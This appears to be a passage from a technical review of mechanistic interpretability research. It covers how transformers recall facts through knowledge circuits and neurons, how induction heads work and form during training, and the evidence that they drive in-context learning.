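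The best evidence that these contributions are separate is that a head sometimes promotes an answer to the wrong question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". This should not happen if the relation controlled everything the heads extracted. However, the two accounts are compatible. Chughtai and colleagues note that the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the subject, and that mixed heads favour the correct answer.

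Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was anywhere in the model's top ten tokens. Their method measures only a component's direct effect on the logits, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The additive account may help explain why facts work in only one direction. For example, the edit that changed the model's answer for Canada's capital didn't change its answer for what Ottawa is the capital of. A head that attends to "Canada" and extracts its capital doesn't help when the prompt starts with "Ottawa". Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

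### Knowledge circuits

If many components contribute to a fact, it makes sense to look for the whole set at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, did this for 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, in which each component receives input from all those in earlier layers. Then they went through the connections one at a time, replacing what each one carried with zero, and calculated

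score = log P(answer with the connection) − log P(answer without it)

If the score was below a threshold, they removed the connection permanently. The remaining connections formed the circuit. There were between 92 and 573 of them, depending on the kind of knowledge, which is less than 10% of the model's connections.

To check whether a circuit was sufficient, they ran it without the rest of the model. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top ten predicted tokens, for the facts used to build the circuit and for new ones.

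| Kind of knowledge | Facts used to build it: full model | Facts used to build it: circuit | New facts: full model | New facts: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

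On average, the circuits kept about three-quarters of the model's performance on the facts used to build them, while random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts. This is a good result for a small part of the model, but the circuits are still much larger than knowledge neurons. Even the smallest has dozens of connections between whole layers and heads, and each of those layers contains thousands of neurons.

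Oddly, some circuits did better than the full model on new facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the removed components were adding noise. The circuit might instead promote every common language whenever the prompt asks for one, which would often put the right language in the top ten even if the circuit held no information about the country. Checking whether the circuit ranked the right language first would help to separate these explanations. We can learn little about new facts from the result for capitals, since the full model also failed on all the new capitals.

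Yao and colleagues found attention heads in the circuits that resemble those in the additive account. For "The official language of France is", a relation head in layer 14 attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". A mover head in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Feed-forward layer 17 then combines these signals, and "French" becomes the top prediction.

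The circuits also help explain errors and edits, though only in individual examples. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model built up both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" until a mover head in layer 15 selected "Malaysian". In another example, a mover head carried "controller" from the subject to the last position, and after a ROME edit it carried the new answer, "Intel". This fits the idea that an edit can override a stored fact instead of replacing it.

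### How the roles change during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the components involved in recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 160 facts, 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 training steps, and the final model after about 650,000 steps. At each stage, they traced back from every predicted token to the components that contributed to it, and gave each component one of four roles:

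- General components are active throughout the sentence.
- Entity components are active mainly for the subject and the answer.
- Relation-answer components are active for the answers to one kind of question, such as those about capitals.
- Fact-answer components are active for the answer to a particular fact.

During training, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early on, 94 of the active heads were general and 19 were specialised for answers. By the end, 233 were general, 78 were relation-answer heads and 99 were fact-answer heads. So the model seems to develop mostly general heads first and more specialised heads later.

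Fact-answer heads, the most specialised, were the least stable. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, relation-answer heads 72%, and fact-answer heads 48%. The sets of fact-answer heads in the last snapshot and the final model had an overlap score of 0.2, though 450,000 training steps separated the two.

Part of the instability may come from how fact-answer heads were defined. A head counted as one if it was active for more than 10% of the tokens in a single answer. Most answers are a few tokens long, so being active for one token was enough. A head close to the cut-off could switch roles without any meaningful change in what it does. Relation-answer heads had to be active across several facts, so their role is less sensitive to this noise.

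Feed-forward layers looked much steadier. All 32 were active throughout, and most had a general role. Some shifted to relation-answer roles around the time the model began to answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. This stability doesn't show that individual neurons are stable, because each layer contains thousands of them and can look general even if every one is specialised. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the computing resources to study individual neurons.

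### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions require the model to combine two facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

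Superposition can make single neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers used features as their units instead of neurons. A feature is more likely than a neuron to have one recognisable meaning, such as Texas. To get these features, they trained a transcoder with 30 million of them. A transcoder is the kind of substitute for feed-forward layers that SCAN uses. The substitute is imperfect, so on each prompt they added correction terms to make up the difference from the original model.

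They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the links are their effects on one another. After removing weak links and grouping similar features by hand, they found this main path:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate features for naming a capital.
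- "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin".

The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both reasoning and a shortcut. Yao and colleagues also found that GPT-2 could give the final answer to their two-step prompts even after they removed the words for the first step, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps.

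The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

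This shows that the model has a separate representation of the state, which it can combine with a request for the capital. It is less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which can do more than remove information. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to "Dallas".

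### What is left of the knowledge neuron?

Researchers may not have needed to use features instead of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they used a feed-forward layer's outputs, which mix all its neurons together, instead of the neurons' own values. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons' values made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features by replacing integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge attribution, with a faster and more accurate method. About 200 neurons then reproduced almost all of the model's behaviour on the test.

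They also repeated the Dallas experiment. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 high-scoring ones and sorted the 23 into six groups, much like those in Claude. Changing the values of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in layer 23 had an especially large effect. Changing its value alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. So single neurons can have strong and understandable effects on recall, as Dai and colleagues claimed.

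But this neuron contributes the idea of naming a capital, whichever state is involved. The "Texas" neurons represent a state, and the model could presumably also use them for questions about its governor or largest city. Even the group for saying "Austin" includes a neuron that responds to words ending in "un". None of the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues selected appears to hold the link between Texas and Austin. The link might lie among the 234 neurons they left out, or in how the groups interact.

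This division of labour may explain why facts with the same relation often shared knowledge neurons in BERT. In Pythia, feed-forward layers at the answer position promote a whole class of answers, and facts with the same relation would share neurons that do this. The comparison is only suggestive, because BERT is a different kind of model.

The broader claim that feed-forward layers store factual information is better supported. In GPT-2 XL, the early feed-forward layers supply most of the model's information about a subject, although Choe and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen may rely more on attention. These studies offer little support for the narrower claim that a few neurons store each fact.

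## How does an induction head work, and how does it form?

An induction head repeats patterns from the prompt, so it doesn't need to store facts learned in training, as knowledge neurons may do. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, a tokenizer may split "Dursleys" into several tokens. Once the name has appeared in a passage from *Harry Potter*, an induction head can help the model complete it when its first token appears again.

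Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers. They could explain the heads' behaviour in these models from the weights alone, which nobody has done for a knowledge neuron.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Two separate sets of weights control an attention head. One determines where the head attends. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for attention from position i to position j is

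score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and the query-key matrix, W_QK, combines the weights that produce queries and keys. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, A(i, j). The other set of weights determines what the head adds to the stream at position i:

output(i) = A(i, 1) W_OV x₁ + A(i, 2) W_OV x₂ + … + A(i, i) W_OV xᵢ

The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head moves from each position. If W_OV raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, the head copies that token.

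Copying is common among attention heads. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do it. An induction head differs from other copying heads in where it attends. In the sequence A B … A, it attends from the second A to B because B came just after the first A.

### Why a single layer has trouble

In the first layer, the vector at B's position encodes only the token B and possibly its position. It has no information about the token before B, so no choice of W_QK can give B a high attention score for following A.

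A one-layer model can still learn cruder patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For instance, a head can raise the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. These patterns come from the training data and apply only to particular tokens. They also lead to odd mistakes. If the same head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its attention depends on "keep" and the current token, but its output depends only on "keep", so it cannot link "in" to "mind".

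Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer could solve the task by some other method only if it were very large. They define a layer's size as the number of heads, times the length of the vectors, times the bits of precision in each number. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on every input, its size must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. With two layers, the required size grows with the logarithm of the length. If the input grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the minimum size for one layer is multiplied by 1,000, while the size needed with two layers only about doubles.

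In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants one of them. If Alice doesn't know which one and only she can send a message, she must send at least k bits. Their problem can be written as a sequence with a marker before each bit, "?" for the bit Bob wants and 0 for the others, and another "?" at the end. A model that performs induction will output the bit that followed the first "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

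In a single layer, each token contributes to the final position independently of its neighbours. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's markers, and send him the total. This message is about as long as the layer's size, so if the size were much smaller than k, the message would be shorter than the minimum, which is impossible.

This result concerns very long inputs and leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not rule out induction in one layer of a practical model. By this measure, a layer of GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers has a size of about 147,000, far more than the model's longest input of 1,024 tokens. Training experiments give more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer models of ordinary design for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and induction heads never formed in them. Sanford and colleagues cite work by Bietti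 and colleagues, who found it hard to train one-layer models on the task but succeeded with two layers.

### The two-head circuit

With two layers, an earlier head can supply the missing information. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds an encoded copy of that token to the stream. Let e(A) be the starting vector for A, and let P be the previous-token head's output-value matrix. After this head has acted, the vector at B's position is approximately

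x = e(B) + P e(A)

It now contains both B and the fact that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A and compares it with the key at B's position. The relevant part of the score is

e(A)ᵀ W_QK P e(A)

For induction to work, the combined matrix W_QK P must give a high score when the two tokens match and a low score when they differ. The encoded copy of A at B's position then draws the head's attention there. W_OV picks out B rather than the copy of A, and raises B's logit.

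For the sequence A B C A, suppose a match gives a score of 4 and every other position gives 0. The attention weight on B is then e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. If a match gives a score of 1, the weight is e/(e + 3), or about 0.48.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Does that match the current A? | Attention if a match scores 4 | Attention if a match scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | No | 0.02 | 0.17 |
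| 2 | B | A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 3 | C | B | No | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 4 | A | C | No | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The score needed also increases with the length of the prompt. If there were 1,000 positions and still only one match, a score of 4 would put 5% of the attention on B. Reaching 95% would take a score of almost 10.

Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when the output of one head changes the keys of a later head. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). K- and Q-composition affect where the later head attends, and V-composition affects what information it moves.

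To test their explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model could not rely on which tokens usually go together, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the eigenvalues of the matrices for matching and copying. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens match themselves or raise their own logits. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. Elhage and colleagues treat this as good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

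They later found a software bug that had made the circuit look simpler than it was. The previous-token head was still important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

### Blending short and long matches

A single earlier occurrence of A is weak evidence that B will follow again, so the low match score in the example is not necessarily a defect. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that spreading the attention can improve predictions.

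Before neural networks, language models often estimated probabilities by counting n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Long contexts are more informative but rarely recur, so these models blended estimates from long and short contexts, a technique called smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues show mathematically that a two-layer induction circuit can do something very similar.

In their construction, several first-layer heads copy the last k tokens to each position. The second-layer head then compares the context before each earlier token with the current context. In the simplest version, an earlier token's weight is

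weight = e^(β × number of matching context tokens)

Here β is the score for each matching token. The predicted probability of a token m is the total weight of the positions that contain m, divided by the total weight of all positions.

In the sequence A B C A, the context is just the current A. With a β of 1, the predictions are 0.475 for B, 0.350 for A and 0.175 for C. This is exactly the same as a blend of two simpler estimates. One looks only at what followed A and gives B a probability of 1. The other uses how often each token appears in the sequence, which gives 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The blend gives them weights of 30% and 70%. With a β of 4, the weights are 93% and 7%. (D'Angelo and colleagues leave out the first position, which has no complete context, but the principle is the same.)

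With a context of two tokens, partial matches matter too. Suppose the text ends in "X A". Earlier, B followed "X A" once, and C followed "Y A" three times. Ignoring the rest of the text, these are the total weights:

| Score per matching token | B: one full match | C: three partial matches | Favoured token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 8.2 | C, narrowly |
| 4 | 2,981 | 164 | B, by a wide margin |

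A very high β therefore makes the circuit count only full matches, while a lower one lets several partial matches outweigh one full match. This resembles Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical method that averages estimates from contexts of different lengths. But that method uses fixed weights, while the circuit's weights depend on how many matches each sequence contains. The circuit can also use matches with gaps, such as an earlier context with the same older token but a different recent one.

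A special token at the start of the text allows another kind of smoothing. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that induction heads attend to this token when they find no match, and they interpreted it as a resting position. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, it adds a small amount to the count of every possible token. If the vocabulary has V tokens and a full match has occurred N times, of which N(m) were followed by m, the prediction is

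P(m) = [N(m) + α] / [N + αV]

With a vocabulary of five tokens and an α of 1, if a context has occurred once and was followed by B, then B gets a probability of 1/3 and every other token gets 1/6. Strict counting would give B a probability of 1.

D'Angelo and colleagues then checked whether training produces these methods. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the probabilities for the next token depended on the previous two. These probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from each sequence. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches. Models with a start token used it to smooth the counts and made close to the best possible predictions.

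In another version of the task, contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations. The trained models used partial matches even when there was a start token, and predicted better than any fixed value of α the researchers tried. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did equally well. In the trained models, a match on the most recent token counted for more than a match on the older one, which makes sense for this task.

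One of the trained models was a standard transformer with a feed-forward block, so the result doesn't depend on a simplified architecture. But the experiments used five tokens and two-token contexts, which is far from natural language, and they don't show that induction heads in large models blend matches in the same way.

### A definition based on behaviour

Analysing weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on random tokens that repeat:

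- Prefix matching: the head attends from the current token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it.
- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random so that a head can't succeed just by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times after a start token. The current token, at position t, last appeared 25 positions earlier, so the token that followed it is at position t − 24. The induction score is the average, over all positions t from the second copy onwards, of

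A(t, t − 24) + A(t, t − 49) + A(t, t − 74)

Only the first term applies in the second copy, and only the first two apply in the third. If a head attending from a given token puts 0.6 of its attention on one correct position and 0.2 on another, that token contributes 0.8 to the average.

The induction score measures only attention, so a high score is not enough to satisfy the definition. Olsson and colleagues measure copying with a separate score from −1 to 1, based on how much of the head's positive effect on the logits goes to the attended token. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high induction scores but negative copying scores, so they attended to the right token without promoting it. Both scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose cutoffs for what counts as an induction head.

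### Behaviour and circuit

A head can behave like an induction head without using the two-head circuit described above. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a different mechanism, called Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the next token, B. This mechanism would produce the same scores on repeated random tokens.

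This mechanism needs position information in the residual stream. Some models use positions only to calculate attention, so a head can't copy them to another token. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explanation of the circuit, notes that such models may still be able to compute positions and use the mechanism, but its author knew of no evidence that they do.

Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural scores agree well with measurements of the weights in small attention-only models, but they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with feed-forward layers. When researchers report an induction head in a large model, they usually mean that a head passed the behavioural test.

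Even in two-layer models, the simple circuit is an incomplete explanation. In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns. Scherlis then measured how much of the damage from ablating each head this avoided:

| Head | Idealised attention pattern | Share of the damage avoided |
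|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head | Exact matches of one token, otherwise the start token | About 65% |
| Induction head | As above, plus matches of two tokens | About 75% |

The previous-token head did almost exactly what the theory predicts. The induction head also responded to longer matches, which fits D'Angelo and colleagues' account. About a quarter of the induction head's effect was still unexplained.

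Redwood researchers later tested the explanation more strictly in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces internal values with values from other texts wherever a hypothesis implies that the change shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. According to the research notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the initial hypothesis accounted for only 35% of performance. A revised hypothesis, which allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and changed which information its queries and values could use, accounted for 86%.

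These percentages aren't directly comparable with Scherlis's, because causal scrubbing tests what information the heads use as well as where they attend. Both tests still suggest that the basic idea is right but that its simplest version leaves out a lot. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) also refined the explanation in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, using path patching to test whether a behaviour depends on a particular set of connections.

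*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The paper tells them apart by patching a head's output into a new text. If this raises the probability of later tokens in the word as well as the next token, the head probably carries the whole word.

Some researchers use "induction head" to mean a function rather than a particular attention head. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, defines it as a function that takes one sequence and produces another, so any mechanism with the right output qualifies.

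### Three parts that learn together

Induction heads form suddenly. In Olsson and colleagues' models with two or more layers, they appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the loss fell visibly faster during this period. For the largest models, that was in the first 1–2% of training.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is so abrupt. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task with handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters from different classes, each followed by a label, and then a third character from one of those classes, for which the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise them and had to use the context.

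At first, the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave an accuracy of about 50%. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The model also succeeded with character classes and label pairs that it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general method.

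Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into three parts, which they call subcircuits:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches its query with the right key.
- The induction head copies the label to the output.

Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two, on the assumption that copying was easy to learn.

A simple model shows why three gradual processes can produce a sudden change. Suppose that each part has a strength, a, b or c, and the circuit works perfectly when their product is 1. If training minimises half the squared error, a increases at a rate of

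rate = (1 − abc) × bc

Suppose all three start at 0.1. The rate is only 0.01, because improving one part does little while the others are weak. When all three reach 0.5, the rate is 0.22, more than 20 times as high. If b and c had been 1 from the beginning, the initial rate would have been 0.9, and a would have approached its final value with no plateau. This is a simplified version of Singh and colleagues' model, which uses vectors instead of single numbers.

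Singh and colleagues tested the idea with a technique called clamping. They kept only one head in the second layer and fixed some of the network's internal values from the first step of training, so that one part of the circuit already worked. Then they watched how the network learned the rest. Researchers usually intervene on a finished model or on saved snapshots, which can't show how one part affects the learning of another.

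| Part that already works | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a sudden drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same as with no clamping |
| The whole first layer | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth curve |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth curve, with no plateau |

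Fixing the previous-token head's attention made little difference, although researchers often use this attention to track how an induction head forms. The curve became smooth or nearly smooth only when at most one of the three parts was left to learn. This supports the explanation that the sudden drop comes from the parts interacting, rather than from the network learning one part all at once.

The evidence is strong for this network because clamping directly changes the learning process. It is weaker for language models, which have many more layers, feed-forward components and competing ways to lower the loss. Even this small network used more than one pair of heads, with three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads that partly duplicated one another.

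### How training data affect the timing

Induction heads do not form after a fixed amount of training data. Olsson and colleagues' range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens comes from models mostly trained on the same text in the same order, so the similar timing across models may partly reflect their shared data. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same kind of sudden change. The timing is also less certain for the larger models, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

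Singh and colleagues found that adding either classes of character or labels to the data delayed the sudden drop. When they clamped two of the three parts, more classes slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels greatly slowed the learning of copying but not of matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this.

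In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' study, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens, so long texts are not necessary. He argued that what matters is how much induction helps predict the data. It was essential in Singh and colleagues' task because the random labels made memorisation useless. In ordinary text, a model can make many predictions from common word pairs and other regularities it learned in training, so induction helps mainly where a passage repeats something those regularities would not predict, such as an unfamiliar name.

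## What is the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning?

Induction heads should help a model predict any text that repeats itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* goes much further, arguing that these heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper measures in-context learning by the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Its evidence comes from 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

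Olsson and colleagues give six arguments and grade the strength of each one. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning (a dash means they gave no grade):

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing during training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
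| Ablation | Strong | Medium | – |
| Heads that do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Weak | – | – |
| Continuity from small to large models | – | – | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with feed-forward layers, and medium but only correlational in large models. It rates the evidence for a weaker claim, that induction heads produce some in-context learning, as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and medium in large models.

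### Timing during training

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model during training and measured the token-loss difference and the heads' induction scores in each snapshot. In models with two or more layers, both rose abruptly at the same time. The token-loss difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. In one-layer models, which never formed induction heads, the difference remained small.

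The models' predictions also changed as expected from induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting repeated phrases but worse where a phrase began like an earlier one and ended differently. For example, they became worse at predicting the "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The match in timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may first learn to combine heads in different layers at this point. Induction heads require this ability, but other mechanisms that use the context might require it too. The training schedule is a less likely cause. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising during part of the change, but one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no such change.

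The timing is also weak evidence about what happens later in training. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stays at 0.4, but different mechanisms could produce it at different times, because the model keeps improving at both tokens. As the loss at the 50th token falls, getting 0.4 below it by the 500th is probably harder and may require other mechanisms.

### Changing the architecture

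A stronger test is to change how easily induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning changes too. Normally, the key at B's position contains nothing about the preceding A unless an earlier head has copied it there. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

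Training sets s to a value between 0 and 1 for each head. If s is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost the same as A's normal key, so a later A can attend to B without a previous-token head.

With this change, the token-loss difference rose abruptly even in a one-layer model. In a two-layer model, it rose earlier than in an otherwise identical model with normal keys. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should still have come at the usual time. But the new keys could also help other mechanisms that depend on the previous token, and the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, but that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

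Later experiments suggest that models can copy from the context without standard induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component that copies directly. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network had only 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Yet the modified models were better at copying random sequences.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes attempts to suppress induction heads during training. One method penalised their attention pattern. Even when this lowered the induction scores, the models learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information from neighbouring positions. Another method reset the weights of any head whose induction score became too high, but the model then formed more induction heads than without the resets.

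Training on ordinary text strongly favours copying, usually but not always through induction heads. This supports the idea that copying matters for in-context learning, but the heads that pass the standard test may not do all the copying.

### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence. They removed one head at a time from the small models. They first ran the model normally and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to use the saved weights. This measures what a head contributes to the prediction, but not how it affects where later heads attend. It therefore understates the importance of previous-token heads, which mainly guide the attention of induction heads.

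From the start of the abrupt change to the end of training, induction heads produced almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. This result is convincing because the models are so simple. Apart from a rescaling step, their logits are the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads.

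Removing one of the other heads usually increased the token-loss difference. For example, if removing a head raises a model's average loss from 4.0 to 4.5 at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.9 at the 500th, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model predicts worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the context can make up for some of the damage to the model's other ways of predicting. A change in this measure therefore doesn't always reflect a change in the model's ability to use context.

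Ablations are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers, because removing a head can disrupt a later layer that depends on its usual output. Olsson and colleagues also found two exceptions they could not explain. In a six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect to removing the others. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head largely reversed the change in predictions that had come with the abrupt improvement. They did not ablate heads in their large models because the computation required rises about twentyfold when a model becomes ten times as large.

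Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared attention with feed-forward layers in eight small open models. The test measured how well each model copied from its context. Saldaña Ulloa removed either the head with the highest induction score or the whole feed-forward layer beside it, and also removed 24 random heads, one at a time, for comparison. Positive numbers in the table mean worse copying:

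| Model | Damage from removing the head | Damage from removing the feed-forward layer | Head clearly worse to lose than random heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | No |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | No |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | No |
| OPT 125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | Yes |
| OPT 350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | No |
| Pythia 70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | No |
| Pythia 160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Pythia 410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | Yes |

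In five of the eight models, removing the feed-forward layer reduced performance more than removing the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction heads have a causal role in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than feed-forward layers. The result weakens the case that induction heads produce most in-context learning in such models, because a drop in performance after removing a head doesn't show how much of that learning the head produces.

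But the result is not good evidence that the feed-forward layers do the copying. Removing a layer with thousands of neurons is a much larger intervention than removing one head, and it could damage the model in many ways. The experiment also lacked a comparison with feed-forward layers elsewhere in the model. In the three models where the induction head was clearly more important than random heads, it was also more important than the feed-forward layer.

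The small effects in several models probably reflect redundancy, since removing one induction head leaves the others in place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this by removing whole groups of heads and measuring how much better a model predicted random tokens when they appeared a second time. The five heads that passed the behavioural test for induction accounted for only 60.8% of this gain. Removing a larger group of connected heads, identified from the weights alone, eliminated nearly all of it, though the other heads in the group had almost no effect individually.

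The group ablation gave similar results in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia 2.8B. In the larger models, the group could include more than half the heads in a layer. Induction may therefore be essential for copying even though no small set of heads is responsible for all of it.

### Translation and abstract patterns

Literal copying can't explain how a model translates a sentence or learns a rule from examples. If induction heads drive most in-context learning, they must do more than their definition requires. Olsson and colleagues searched their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, for induction heads that do this.

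When a language model was given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head in layer 7 attended to the earlier versions' equivalent of the next word in the translation, even where the word order differed. The same head had an induction score of 0.85 on repeated random tokens. Its copying score was only 0.20, and it didn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, perhaps because later layers process its output further.

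Another head had an induction score of 0.94 and could match categories. The researchers wrote lines in which the label depended on the types of the two words:

- A month and an animal: 0
- A month and a fruit: 1
- A colour and an animal: 2
- A colour and a fruit: 3

At the colon before a label, this head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines. After "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to the label for "April fish" rather than the one for "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares the word "bird".

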